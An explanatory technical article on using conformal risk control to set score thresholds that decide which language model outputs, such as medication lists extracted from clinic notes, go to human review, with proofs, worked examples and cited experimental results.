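# Conformal risk control for deferring language model outputs to human review, and its dependence on exchangeability

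## How a threshold decides which outputs a person reviews

Conformal risk control is a statistical method for setting how cautious an automated system should be, so that its average error stays below a level its operator picks in advance. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for machine learning models in general. It can be used to decide which of a language model's outputs a person checks before they reach the recipient. Each output has a score, and whether a person reviews it depends on which side of a cutoff the score falls. The method sets the cutoff using past cases with known answers. The guarantee on average error holds for any model, however poor, and for any number of past cases, but only if the new cases resemble the past ones in a specific sense that statisticians call exchangeability.

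### The running case

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to read clinic notes and list the medications each patient is taking. Each note is one case, and the list is the *output*. Most lists will probably be right. In *Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records*, a medical expert checked passages that a model had extracted as records of a patient stopping a drug, and confirmed 93 of 100 for diabetes drugs and 98 of 100 for statins. But the few wrong lists look like all the others. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives nearly the same example, in which a model extracts the wrong medication, reports full confidence, and nothing downstream flags the mistake.

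If a clinician rereads every note, the model saves little work. So the hospital attaches a *score* to each output, a number between 0 and 1 that should be higher when the list is more likely to be right. The score might come from the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its output, or from a confidence rating it generates when prompted. The hospital then fixes a *threshold*, λ. If the score exceeds λ, the hospital *releases* the list into the record without review; otherwise it *defers* the case to a clinician. With λ at 0.90, a list that scores 0.97 is released and one that scores 0.62 is deferred. Raising λ never reduces the number of deferred cases, and at λ = 1 the clinician reviews every case.

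The *loss* is the harm of one decision, on a scale from 0 to some upper bound B. In the simplest version, B is 1. Releasing a wrong list has a loss of 1, and releasing a correct one has a loss of 0. Deferring also has a loss of 0, which assumes that the clinician gets the list right. A finer version could set the loss to the fraction of released entries that are wrong. The *target*, α, is the highest expected loss allowed. With the simple loss and α = 0.05, on average at most 5 notes in 100 should end up with a wrong list that nobody reviewed. Deferring everything meets any target but makes the model pointless, so the hospital wants the lowest λ that keeps the expected loss at or below α.

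In *Conformal Prediction and Verification of Large Language Model Extractions in EHR Data*, Kim, Foty and colleagues (2025) built such a system for clinical notes and evaluated it on 10,000 visits across 898 practices. In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) applied the same design to drug labels and chest X-ray reports, accepting extractions above a threshold and flagging the rest for human review.

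### Why a raw confidence cutoff promises nothing

The obvious policy is to release every list that scores above 0.95 and expect at most 5% of the released lists to be wrong. This works if the score is a calibrated probability, meaning that lists scoring 0.95 are right 95% of the time, lists scoring 0.99 are right 99% of the time, and so on. Write S for the score and a(S) for the true share of correct lists at that score. Then the error rate among released lists splits into two parts:

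P(wrong | S > λ) = E(1 − S | S > λ) + E(S − a(S) | S > λ)

The first part is always below 1 − λ, the 5% the hospital intended. The second is the average overconfidence among the released lists, and choosing λ = 0.95 does not limit it. Because only released outputs enter the second part, a model can look well calibrated over all its outputs and still be overconfident on the ones it releases. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) derives the corresponding identity for a score that measures danger instead of reliability.

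Language models often overstate their confidence by a large margin. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models from 2024 and 2025 to give a probability with each answer. Average confidence was 88%, and average accuracy was 79%. The gap varied with difficulty. On the hardest version of a task about predicting lifespans, average confidence was 34.2% against a true probability of 9.6%, while on science trivia most models were underconfident. Kotte found average confidence between 74% and 97% on tasks where the actual loss ranged from 3% to 80%. The cutoff may filter almost nothing from small models, because instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026).

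A fixed correction, such as subtracting ten points from every score, would not help much, because the scores are too low for some kinds of text and too high for others. Shrestha and Kim found GPT-4.1 underconfident on most sections of US drug labels and overconfident on X-ray reports. It was also overconfident on the drug labels' section on use in children, where only 74.3% of its extractions were correct. For anatomical findings in the X-ray reports, the cutoff had to be above 0.999 to bring the error among accepted extractions down to 10% on the labelled data.

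Messoudi and Mansar tested the trusting policy, which sets the cutoff equal to the target, on tasks with no human reviewer. Their system allowed a prompt or discarded a document only when the danger score was low enough. Otherwise it blocked the prompt or kept the document, and this fallback took the place of the clinician's review. Across six datasets and targets from 5% to 50%, the policy exceeded the target in 105 of 250 settings. The largest overshoot was 73 percentage points, on a 5% target. The policy also failed with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, whose scores on one moderation dataset led to 43.4% errors among the prompts let through, against a 15% target.

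The same policy can also be far too strict. On another moderation dataset, a commercial scoring model called Jev let through only 68.7% of harmless prompts, with an error rate of 3.3% when 15% was allowed. A cutoff chosen by statistical test let through 96.8% and stayed within the target. In the hospital, an overly strict policy would mean that clinicians reread lists that were fine.

### Why tuning the cutoff on past cases overshoots

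A more careful hospital would use the score only to rank lists from doubtful to safe, not as a probability. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that ranking alone does not determine the error rate among the accepted outputs. But the hospital can take a few hundred past notes with known answers, try every threshold, and keep the lowest one at which no more than 5% of the released lists were wrong.

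This is much better, but it still tends to let through too many errors. If a threshold's true error rate is 6%, there is about a 44% chance of seeing five errors or fewer among 100 past lists that it would release. The hospital tests many thresholds and chooses the least cautious one that passes, so it tends to pick one that was lucky on those notes and will probably have a higher error rate on new ones.

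In Messoudi and Mansar's experiments, thresholds tuned this way exceeded the target on fresh data in 108 of 209 settings. That is roughly the rate expected from a cutoff set right at the target with no margin, and some of the excess is noise in the test data. The misses averaged about 2.3 points and reached 8.57 at worst, far smaller than those of the trusting policy. At the strict 5% target, however, 19 of 23 tuned thresholds went over. A third policy, which accepted a threshold only after a statistical test with a safety margin, went over in 12 of 153 settings but returned no usable threshold in 129 others.

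Shrestha and Kim found the same drift in X-ray reports, a setting close to the running case. On half of their data, they chose the lowest threshold that kept errors to at most 10% of accepted extractions, with no allowance for sampling error. On the other half, 12.4% of GPT-4.1's accepted extractions were wrong, as were 13.0% of those from Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open-weight model. These figures come from a single random split of 100 reports, so the exact size of the excess is not very reliable.

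Larger misses occur. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) studies cascades, in which a cheap model passes the cases it is unsure about to an expensive one. It reports that when users asked for 90% precision (the share of selected records that truly belong), earlier ways of choosing the cutoff from a labelled sample often gave less than 65%.

### Split conformal prediction and the rank argument

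Conformal methods use the same data, a *calibration set* of n labelled cases that the hospital has held out. Labelled means that a clinician has recorded the right answer for each case, and held out means that nobody has used the cases to train the model, write its prompt or design the score. Conformal methods differ in their calculation, which also accounts for one case not yet seen.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in split conformal prediction, an older method. Its product is a *prediction set*, a set of candidate answers that misses the true one at most α of the time. Narrow the hospital's task to a single question, which blood thinner the patient takes, with a fixed list of candidate drugs and "none" among them. The procedure is then:

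1. For each calibration note, compute how badly the correct answer fits according to the model, for instance one minus the probability the model gives it. This number is the *nonconformity score*. It runs the opposite way to the hospital's score, since high values are bad.
2. Sort the n numbers from smallest to largest and take the one in position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Call it q.
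3. For a new note, compute the nonconformity score of every candidate, and keep the candidates at or below q.

The set contains the true drug exactly when that drug's nonconformity score is at most q. If the cases are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new note's score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when it is sorted with the n calibration scores from lowest to highest. It is at most q exactly when it takes one of the first k places, which has probability k/(n + 1). Step 2 made k large enough for this probability to be at least 1 − α, and ties can only raise it.

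The extra 1 matters most when there are few calibration notes. With 20 notes and α = 0.10, tuning on past cases would set the threshold at the 18th smallest number, because that covers 18 of the 20, or 90%. But a new note falls at or below the 18th number with probability 18/21, so the sets miss 14.3% of the time. The conformal rule computes 21 × 0.90 = 18.9 and rounds up to the 19th number, so the sets miss 2 times in 21, or 9.5%. With 1,000 notes, the miss rate without the extra 1 exceeds 10% by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For α = 0.05 and fewer than 19 notes, k is larger than n, and the only safe set is the full list of candidates.

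The survey *Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines cases as *exchangeable* when their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or its probabilities are miscalibrated, but a bad model produces large, unhelpful prediction sets.

The hospital can already use prediction sets as a crude release rule, releasing an answer when the set contains only one candidate and deferring otherwise. A released answer can be wrong only if the set missed the true drug, so at most a fraction α of all notes end up with a wrong answer that nobody reviewed. But the rule needs a list of candidate answers, which doesn't exist when the output is a full medication list in free text. It also treats every miss as equally bad. Conformal risk control removes both restrictions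 by setting the threshold λ directly from the average loss, adding a term to account for the unseen case. Like prediction sets, it relies on the new case being equally likely to have been any of the n + 1 cases.

### From the reject option to risk control

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described a rule by which a classifier declines to answer when no class is probable enough, and worked out how the error rate falls as the rejection rate rises. The rule is optimal when the true probabilities are known. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the field to that paper and to work by Martin Hellman in the same year. It also distinguishes rejecting a case because it is ambiguous from rejecting it because it is unlike anything in the training data. From the late 1990s, Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed conformal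 prediction, which does not require knowing the probabilities. Research on rejection continued separately under the name selective classification. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener published on its foundations in 2010, and Yonatan Geifman and El-Yaniv extended it to deep neural networks in 2017. Risk control brought the two lines of research together. In 2021, Stephen Bates and colleagues showed how to bound losses other than a simple miss, with high probability over the draw of the calibration set. Conformal risk control followed in 2022 with a simpler procedure that bounds the expected loss, provided that the loss never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious.

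## How conformal risk control sets the threshold, and why the bound holds

Conformal risk control uses the same calculation as tuning by hand, plus one extra term. For each candidate threshold λ, the hospital works out the loss that each of its n calibration notes would have had, and averages them. Call this average R(λ). Angelopoulos and colleagues then choose

λ̂ = the smallest λ for which (n/(n+1)) · R(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α

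If no λ satisfies the inequality, λ̂ is the most cautious setting, which here means that a clinician reviews every note.

The left side is an average over n + 1 notes, using the actual losses for the n calibration notes and B, the largest possible loss, for the new note, whose loss is unknown. Rearranged, the condition becomes R(λ) ≤ α − (B − α)/n, so the method amounts to ordinary tuning with a slightly lower target. With B = 1 and α = 5%, the target drops by 0.95 percentage points for 100 calibration notes and by less than 0.1 points for 1,000. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that a binary search finds λ̂ quickly, because R(λ) never increases as λ increases.

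### The proof, premise by premise

By the theorem, the expected loss of the new note at λ̂ is at most α, where the expectation is over the draws of both the calibration notes and the new note. The proof compares λ̂ with a threshold λ′ that the hospital could compute only if it already knew the right answer for the new note. It could then average the losses of all n + 1 notes, without needing B, and take λ′ to be the smallest threshold at which this average is at most α.

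First, λ′ exists because of the premise that *the safest setting has a loss of at most α* for every case. The full average at that setting is then also at most α, so at least one threshold qualifies. Deferral satisfies the premise as long as a deferred note has a loss of 0.

Second, λ̂ is never below λ′. The new note's real loss is at most *the known bound B*, so the full average is never larger than the average with B in place of that loss. Any threshold that passes the hospital's test therefore also passes the test with full information. If no threshold passes the hospital's test, λ̂ is the most cautious setting, and λ′ cannot be above that.

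Third, the new note's loss at λ̂ is no larger than its loss at λ′, because of the second step and the premise that *the loss never rises with λ*. We therefore only need to bound the loss at λ′.

The fourth step uses *exchangeability*. λ′ depends on the n + 1 notes as a collection, so it is the same whichever note arrived last. Under exchangeability, given the collection, each of the n + 1 notes is equally likely to be the new one, so the new note's expected loss at λ′ equals the average loss at λ′ over all n + 1 notes.

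Finally, that full average has to be at most α at λ′ itself. This requires *right-continuity*, which means that the loss at any λ equals the limit of the losses as the threshold decreases to λ. Since the average is at most α at thresholds just above λ′, it is also at most α at λ′. The bound holds for every possible collection of n + 1 notes, so it also holds on average over collections.

As with prediction sets, the bound holds even if the model and the score are poor, and the notes need not be independent. The hospital can satisfy four of the five premises through its choice of loss and release rule, but exchangeability, the remaining premise, depends on which notes arrive after calibration. If those notes come from a new clinic with unfamiliar abbreviations, the fourth step fails, and the other four steps can't establish the bound without it.

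### How close the error comes to the target

The theorem gives only an upper bound on the expected loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove that the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n+1) under three further conditions: the cases are independent draws from one distribution, losses are never negative, and, for each fixed threshold, the probability that a case's loss jumps there is zero.

The argument mirrors the first proof. Let λ″ be the smallest threshold at which the full average plus B/(n+1) is at most α. This test is stricter than the hospital's, so λ̂ is at most λ″ and the loss at λ̂ is at least the loss at λ″. Just below λ″, the full average is still above α − B/(n+1). It can drop by at most B/(n+1) at λ″, because the extra conditions ensure that no two cases' losses jump at the same threshold. The full average at λ″ is therefore at least α − 2B/(n+1). The paper also constructs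 losses that come arbitrarily close to this lower bound, so the factor of 2 cannot be improved in general. For losses that are always 0 or 1, as in split conformal prediction, the lower bound is α − 1/(n+1).

The lower bound also assumes that the least cautious setting would exceed the target error rate. If the model is wrong on only 2% of notes and α is 5%, the hospital releases every note without review, and the error rate stays near 2%.

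Angelopoulos and colleagues ran the method on four tasks, each with 1,000 random splits into calibration and test data. The average losses all fell in the narrow range that the theory predicts:

| Task and loss | n | Target | Lower bound | Mean loss | Standard deviation across splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding gut polyps, share of polyp pixels missed | 1,000 | 10% | 9.80% | 9.87% | 1.14 points |
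| Listing objects in photos, share missed | 4,000 | 10% | 9.95% | 9.96% | 0.52 points |
| Classifying images in a hierarchy, distance from the true class | 30,000 | 5% | 4.99% | 4.99% | 0.11 points |
| Answering questions, one minus word overlap with a correct answer | 2,500 | 30% | 29.92% | 29.96% | 1.50 points |

The last column shows that many individual splits had a loss above the target, which the bound allows because it limits only the average loss. A guarantee that holds for nearly every calibration set requires a larger safety margin.

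### What goes wrong when the loss can rise

The third step of the proof fails if a more cautious threshold can increase a case's loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show with an artificial example that the expected loss can then be almost as large as B, whatever the target.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 candidate thresholds, and a separate fair coin flip sets each case's loss at each threshold to 0 or 1. One further setting, the safest, always has a loss of 0. Take n = 10 and α = 20%. A threshold passes if at most one of the ten calibration cases has a loss of 1 there, which has a probability of 11 in 1,024. At least one of the 1,000 thresholds will almost certainly pass by chance. The rule picks the first that does, and the new case has a loss of 1 there with probability one half. The expected loss is therefore about 50%, against a target of 20%. If the coin is biased towards 1, the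 expected loss approaches 100% as the bias increases, provided there are enough thresholds for at least one to pass by chance.

The repair replaces each case's loss at λ with the largest loss it has at λ or at any more cautious setting. The new loss never rises as the setting becomes more cautious, so the theorem applies to it. It is also never smaller than the original loss, so a bound on it bounds the original too. But in the coin example, nearly every case has a loss of 1 at some more cautious setting, so the repaired rule would almost always choose the safest one. The repair is useful only when the loss is already close to monotone. This restricts what a hospital can ask the method to control, because the share of *released* lists that are wrong is not monotone. Raising the threshold can remove correct lists and leave the wrong ones in.

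### Applying the rule to deferral

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applied conformal risk control to a language model that either answers a question or declines to. It used the simple loss from the running case, with B = 1, so the expected loss is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly.

This loss never rises with λ, because a higher threshold can only turn releases into deferrals. This assumes the output stays the same. If the hospital also changed the prompt when it raised the threshold, a correct list could become a wrong one, and the loss could rise.

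The loss is right-continuous in λ because the hospital releases a list only when its score is strictly above λ. A wrong list with score s has a loss of 1 for every λ below s and 0 from λ = s upward. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues instead release when the score is at or above λ, so the loss is still 1 at λ = s and drops to 0 only above it, which means it is not right-continuous.

The difference is harmless if scores never tie or if the hospital searches a finite list of thresholds. Otherwise it can be serious. For example, if the score is 0.9 for every list, 30% of the lists are wrong, and the target is 10%, then every threshold above 0.9 defers everything and passes, and the lower limit of the passing thresholds is 0.9. A hospital that deploys 0.9 releases every list under the "at or above" rule, with a 30% error rate, but defers every list under the strict rule.

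With this loss, the formula reduces to counting. Let k be the number of calibration lists that would be released and wrong at a given threshold. The condition is (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, or

k ≤ α(n + 1) − 1

For n = 1,000 and α = 5%, the right side is 49.05, so the hospital may accept at most 49 released errors in calibration. Someone tuning the threshold by hand would accept 50. The correction lowers the limit by at most one error, which is enough to bring the *average* error rate over calibration sets under the target, but far too small to prevent a good share of individual calibration sets from giving an error rate above 5%.

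The formula also gives a minimum number of calibration notes. If n is below 1/α − 1, the right side is negative and the hospital must defer everything, even if every calibration list was correct. For a 5% target the minimum is 19 notes, the same as for prediction sets. It is 99 for a 1% target and 999 for 0.1%.

### A threshold worked by hand

Suppose the hospital has 19 calibration notes and a 10% target. The model's lists were right for 14 notes and wrong for five, and the wrong lists scored 0.92, 0.81, 0.66, 0.40 and 0.22. The allowed number of released errors is 0.10 × 20 − 1 = 1.

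| Threshold λ | Wrong lists released (k) | (k + 1)/20 | At most 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 or higher | 0 | 5% | Yes |
| From 0.81 up to 0.92 | 1 | 10% | Yes |
| From 0.66 up to 0.81 | 2 | 15% | No |
| From 0.40 up to 0.66 | 3 | 20% | No |
| From 0.22 up to 0.40 | 4 | 25% | No |
| Below 0.22 | 5 | 30% | No |

The smallest threshold that passes is λ̂ = 0.81. At that setting the hospital releases the wrong list that scored 0.92 and defers the one that scored exactly 0.81. The scores of the 14 correct lists don't affect λ̂. They only determine how much work the system saves, which the theorem does not guarantee. If ten of them are above 0.81, the hospital releases 11 of the 19 lists, and if only two are, it releases three.

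Now let a twentieth note arrive whose list is wrong and scores 0.95. The hospital releases it, and an error goes into the record. To see why the 10% bound still holds, give each of the 20 notes a turn as the new one, with the other 19 as calibration data:

- If the 0.95 list is the new one, the threshold is 0.81, and the hospital releases it.
- If the 0.92 list is the new one, the two highest wrong scores among the others are 0.95 and 0.81. The threshold is again 0.81, and the hospital releases the 0.92 list.
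- If any of the other four wrong lists is the new one, the threshold is 0.92, and the hospital defers it.
- If one of the 14 correct lists is the new one, the loss is 0 whatever happens.

Two of the 20 turns end in an error, which is exactly 10%. In general, let K be α(n + 1) rounded down to a whole number. If no two scores tie, λ̂ is the K-th highest score among the wrong calibration lists, and exactly K of the n + 1 turns end in an error. If there are fewer than K wrong lists, the hospital releases everything. For n = 1,000 and α = 5%, the expected error rate is 50/1,001, or 4.995%, provided the model makes enough mistakes to reach K.

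The finer loss, the fraction of released entries that are wrong, gives a different threshold. Suppose the five flawed lists, from the highest score to the lowest, have 20%, 50%, 25%, 100% and 50% of their entries wrong. The released losses must now sum to at most 1. The first three sum to 0.95 and the fourth would bring the sum to 1.95, so the threshold falls from 0.81 to 0.40. The hospital releases more lists, but with a weaker guarantee about each.

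The hospital could also give some errors more weight. If a wrong blood thinner has a loss of 10 and every other mistake a loss of 1, B rises to 10, and so does the loss assumed for the unseen note. With α still at 0.05, the hospital would need at least 199 notes before it could release anything. Alternatively, it could set separate targets, such as 5% for any wrong list and 1% for a wrong blood thinner. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that it is enough to compute a threshold for each loss and use the most cautious one, since no loss is then higher than it would be at its own threshold.

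### The question-answering experiments

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method with Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023. Later models have long surpassed it, so its error rates are out of date, but the comparison between ways of choosing and scoring is still informative. They used 1,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and 4,000 questions from Temporal Sequences, which asks when a person could have gone somewhere, given where others saw them during the day. They kept a fifth of each dataset for testing. From the rest they drew calibration sets of various sizes, starting at ten questions, with ten draws for each size. They graded answers by automatically comparing them with the reference answer.

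They compared three scores. For the first two, they took the model's default answer and sampled ten more answers to the same question with some randomness. The *match count* is the number of these that agree with the default answer, as judged by the model one pair at a time. For the *expected match count*, they used a single prompt to ask the model how many of the ten agree, then averaged the possible replies, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. This score can take any value in a range, not just whole numbers like the match count. The third score is the log-probability of the default answer, which tends to fall as an answer gets longer, whether or not the answer is right.

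With the largest calibration sets (3,200 questions for Temporal Sequences and 800 for TriviaQA), conformal risk control gave these results:

| Dataset and target | Score | Answered and wrong | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Expected match count | 3.5% | 33.1% |
| | Match count | 1.5% | 40.5% |
| | Log-probability | 3.8% | 61.4% |
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Expected match count | 8.2% | 11.7% |
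| | Match count | 6.5% | 11.2% |
| | Log-probability | 8.4% | 21.9% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Expected match count | 7.1% | 65.3% |
| | Match count | 0% | 100% |
| | Log-probability | 6.2% | 54.4% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | Expected match count | 14.2% | 11.5% |
| | Match count | 13.4% | 14.0% |
| | Log-probability | 14.3% | 37.1% |

Every average stayed below its target, as the theorem predicts. The amount deferred varied widely between scores, so the system's usefulness depends heavily on which score the operator picks. On Temporal Sequences, where some answers are long, log-probability required nearly twice as many deferrals as the expected match count for about the same error. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, log-probability did better than the expected match count at the 10% target and much worse at 20%.

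With the match count as the score, the method deferred every TriviaQA question at the 10% target. Ordinary tuning without the safety margin did the same, so the margin was not the cause. Many answers tied for the highest count, with all ten samples in agreement, and enough of these were wrong that releasing them alone would have exceeded the target. No threshold could separate the tied answers, so they had to be released or deferred together. The lower bound excludes this case by assuming that losses don't jump together. Scores based on agreement also cannot detect an error that the model makes every time.

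The effect of the extra term is visible with small calibration sets. At the 5% target on Temporal Sequences, conformal risk control deferred everything with 10 and 15 calibration questions, as it must with fewer than 19. With the expected match count as the score, tuning without the extra term answered most questions at those sizes, with average errors of 7.9% and 6.8%. With 30 questions, tuning had an average error of 5.3%, compared with 2.3% for conformal risk control. With 900, both averaged 3.7%. Conformal risk control exceeded the target once with this score, averaging 5.4% with 20 questions, but an average of only ten draws is noisy enough to explain that.

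With large calibration sets, the test errors were further below the target than the theory predicts. For the 20% target on TriviaQA, the expected match count had a calibration loss of about 19.7%, including the extra term, but a test loss of 14.2%. The most likely reason is that the test set happened to be easy. It had only 200 questions, so chance alone would typically move an error rate of this size by almost three percentage points. The small spread that the paper reports across calibration draws does not seem to include this variation.

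### The part of the error budget that goes unused

In October 2026, Bai and Ramdas proved in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* that another rule has the same guarantee as conformal risk control and never chooses a more cautious threshold from the same calibration data. For many losses, it chooses a less cautious one.

Bai and Ramdas start from the count in the worked example, which treats each of n + 1 cases in turn as the new one and adds up the n + 1 losses. They show that a rule that ignores the order of the calibration cases keeps the expected loss at or below α for every exchangeable distribution exactly when this total is at most α(n + 1) for every possible collection of cases. If the total for some collection is lower, their method divides the difference equally among the n + 1 turns as extra allowed loss. It then lowers the threshold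 as far as these allowances permit, checking every value that the new case could take. The result is also a valid rule, so the step can be repeated.

Their smallest example has two kinds of case, one with a loss of 1 − λ and the other with a loss of (1 − λ)/2. There are two calibration cases, and the target is an expected loss of at most 50%. When both calibration cases are of the milder kind, conformal risk control sets the threshold λ to 1/2. The threshold is that high partly because the method assumes a loss of 1 for the new case at every λ, although no case can lose more than 1 − λ. A 2025 refinement uses 1 − λ as the bound instead, which lowers the threshold to 1/4.

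If the new case is of the more harmful kind, the losses over the three turns are 3/4, 3/10 and 3/10, which add up to 1.35, still 0.15 below the limit of 1.5. Allowing each turn a third of that difference, or 0.05, lets λ fall to 1/5. Repeating the step brings λ down towards 1/8. At 1/8, no valid rule can improve on the result for one calibration set without being more cautious on another.

Bai and Ramdas also tested the method on images from 100 classes in 20 groups. The system could name a class, name a group of five classes, or decline to narrow the answer down, and the loss increased with the answer's distance from the truth. With 50 calibration images and a 15% target, conformal risk control had an average loss of 14.21%, and its answers covered 10.77 classes on average. After 500 rounds, the improved rule had an average loss of 14.95%, and its answers covered 8.92 classes on average.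 The first 50 rounds gave at least 95% of the gain. All 500 rounds took between about 3 and 140 milliseconds per image, which is little compared with the time a language model needs to write an answer.

For the hospital's simple loss, there is much less to gain. If no two scores tie, the turns contain K errors and the limit is α(n + 1), so the unused part is always less than one error in n + 1 turns. It is zero in the worked example and less than a tenth of a percentage point of risk with 1,000 notes. The hospital could use it only by releasing some lists at random, because lowering the threshold to release one more wrong list would add a whole error.

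Fractional losses and tied scores can leave more of the allowed risk unused. In the TriviaQA case where using the match count meant deferring every answer, the entire 10% went unused. A simple remedy for ties is to add a tiny random number to every score, in both calibration and deployment. This keeps the cases exchangeable and lets the threshold fall between answers that had the same count, although which of those answers a person reviews is then random.

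## Which error rate is bounded, and with what certainty

With the simple loss, conformal risk control limits the share of all notes that end in an unreviewed error, but only on average over calibration sets. That share can still exceed the target with the one calibration set the hospital has. The method does not limit the share of released lists that are wrong.

Some papers use the name "conformal risk control" for other guarantees. Kotte's version limits the error among released outputs with a stated probability. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters the claims in a model's answers about images, also uses the name for a procedure of that kind. Both rely on statistical tests with safety margins, not on Angelopoulos and colleagues' rule for λ̂.

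### Errors among all notes and errors among released lists

The *joint error rate* is the share of all notes whose list is both released and wrong. The *selective error rate* is the share of released lists that are wrong, so it equals the joint rate divided by the share of lists released. If the hospital releases 20% of its lists and the joint rate is 5%, 25% of the released lists are wrong.

Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, used conformal risk control to decide which of a model's answers to mathematics problems to submit. Their target for the joint rate, the share of all problems for which the model submits a wrong answer, was 6.5%. On Omni-MATH, a hard benchmark, their fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B met the target, submitting wrong answers to 5.8% of the problems. It submitted correct answers to 16.6%, so about 26% of the submitted answers were wrong. In Abbasi-Yadkori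 and colleagues' TriviaQA experiment with a 10% target and the expected match count, roughly one answer in five was wrong.

A joint bound can hold even when the score has nothing to do with correctness. Suppose 30% of the model's lists are wrong. Conformal risk control will release about one list in six, which brings the joint rate down to 5%. But 30% of the released lists will still be wrong, the same share as if the hospital had released them all.

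A manager who wants to know how many errors enter the records each month needs the joint rate, but a doctor who opens one record and sees an unreviewed list needs the selective rate. The joint rate is never higher than the selective rate, so a bound on the selective rate is enough for both people, but a bound on the joint rate is not enough for the doctor.

### Why the theorem does not cover the selective rate

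The selective error rate can rise with the threshold, which violates one of the proof's premises. In the worked example with 19 calibration notes, the threshold was 0.81 and one released list, with a score of 0.92, was wrong. Suppose ten correct lists also scored above 0.81, nine of them below 0.90 and one at 0.95. Then 1 of the 11 released lists is wrong, a selective error rate of 9%. Raising the threshold to 0.90 leaves two released lists, one of which is wrong, so the rate rises to 50%.

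Collecting more notes would not necessarily solve this, because the true selective error rate can rise with λ. Raising λ slightly removes the lists that score right at λ, and the rate falls only if those lists are wrong more often than the released lists as a whole. If a model makes many of its mistakes at the very top of its confidence range, the true rate rises as λ approaches the top.

The rate is also a ratio, but conformal risk control needs an average of losses from individual cases. To rewrite the bound in that form, let A be 1 if the hospital releases the list and 0 if it defers, and let L be 1 if the list is wrong and 0 if it is right. The selective error rate is at most α exactly when the expected value of A(L − α) is at most 0. Each wrong release adds 1 − α, each correct release subtracts α, and a deferral adds nothing. Deferring a correct list therefore raises its contribution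 from −α to 0. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) makes the same point about admitting answers, which lowers the loss if the answer is correct and raises it if the answer is wrong.

The usual repair for a non-monotone loss, which uses the largest loss at any more cautious setting, doesn't help here. It would set the contribution of every correct list to 0, leaving nothing to offset the errors. The average plus the allowance for the unseen case would then always exceed 0, and the hospital would have to defer everything.

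### How far one calibration set can miss

Even for the joint rate, the theorem bounds only the average over calibration sets. If the notes are independent, the loss is the simple one and no scores are tied, we can calculate exactly how the true rate varies between those sets.

The threshold λ̂ is the K-th highest score among the wrong calibration lists, where K is α(n + 1) rounded down. Give every calibration note a number U between 0 and 1:

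1. For a wrong list with score s, let U be the joint error rate that the hospital would have with its threshold at s. Across wrong lists, these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and the *base risk* μ, the error rate if the hospital released everything.
2. For a correct list, draw U at random, spread evenly between μ and 1.

A note is wrong with probability μ, so all n numbers are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Among wrong lists, a higher score means a lower U, so if at least K lists are wrong, the wrong list with the K-th highest score has the K-th smallest U. That U is the true joint error rate at λ̂. The K-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers follows a Beta(K, n + 1 − K) distribution.

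For n = 1,000 and α = 5%, K is 50 and the distribution is Beta(50, 951). Its mean is 50/1,001, or 4.995%, and its standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points. The 50th smallest number is above 5% exactly when at most 49 of the 1,000 numbers are below 5%, which has a probability of about 48%. So close to half of all calibration sets give the hospital a joint error rate above its target, provided the model makes enough errors for the target to matter. A larger calibration set makes the excess smaller but no less common:

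| Calibration notes | Chance that the true joint rate is above 5% | Rate that one calibration set in ten exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 49% | 5.3% |

This kind of average is useful to a company that calibrates a separate threshold for each of several hundred clinics, because its overall error rate will be close to 5%. It is less useful to a single hospital that calibrates once and keeps the threshold for a year.

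The hospital may prefer a *high-probability guarantee*, under which the true rate is at most α for all but a fraction δ of possible calibration sets. The simplest margin that achieves this comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded losses can fall below its expected value. The hospital releases at λ only if

R(λ) + B · √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) ≤ α

With B = 1, n = 1,000 and δ = 10%, the added term is 3.4 percentage points, so at most 1.6% of the calibration notes can be released errors. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the loss, so it is valid for fractional losses but overly conservative when errors are rare. For a loss of 0 or 1, the number of released errors has a binomial distribution, so the hospital can instead accept k errors only if a true rate of 5% would produce k or fewer with a probability of at most 10%.

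| Rule for 1,000 notes and a 5% target | Released errors allowed | What stays at or below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning by hand | 50 | Only the rate on the calibration notes |
| Conformal risk control | 49 | The average true rate over calibration sets |
| Exact binomial test, δ = 10% | 40 | The true rate for at least 90% of calibration sets |
| Hoeffding margin, δ = 10% | 16 | The true rate for at least 90% of calibration sets |
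| Conformal risk control with a 0.5% target | 4 | The true rate for at least 90% of calibration sets |

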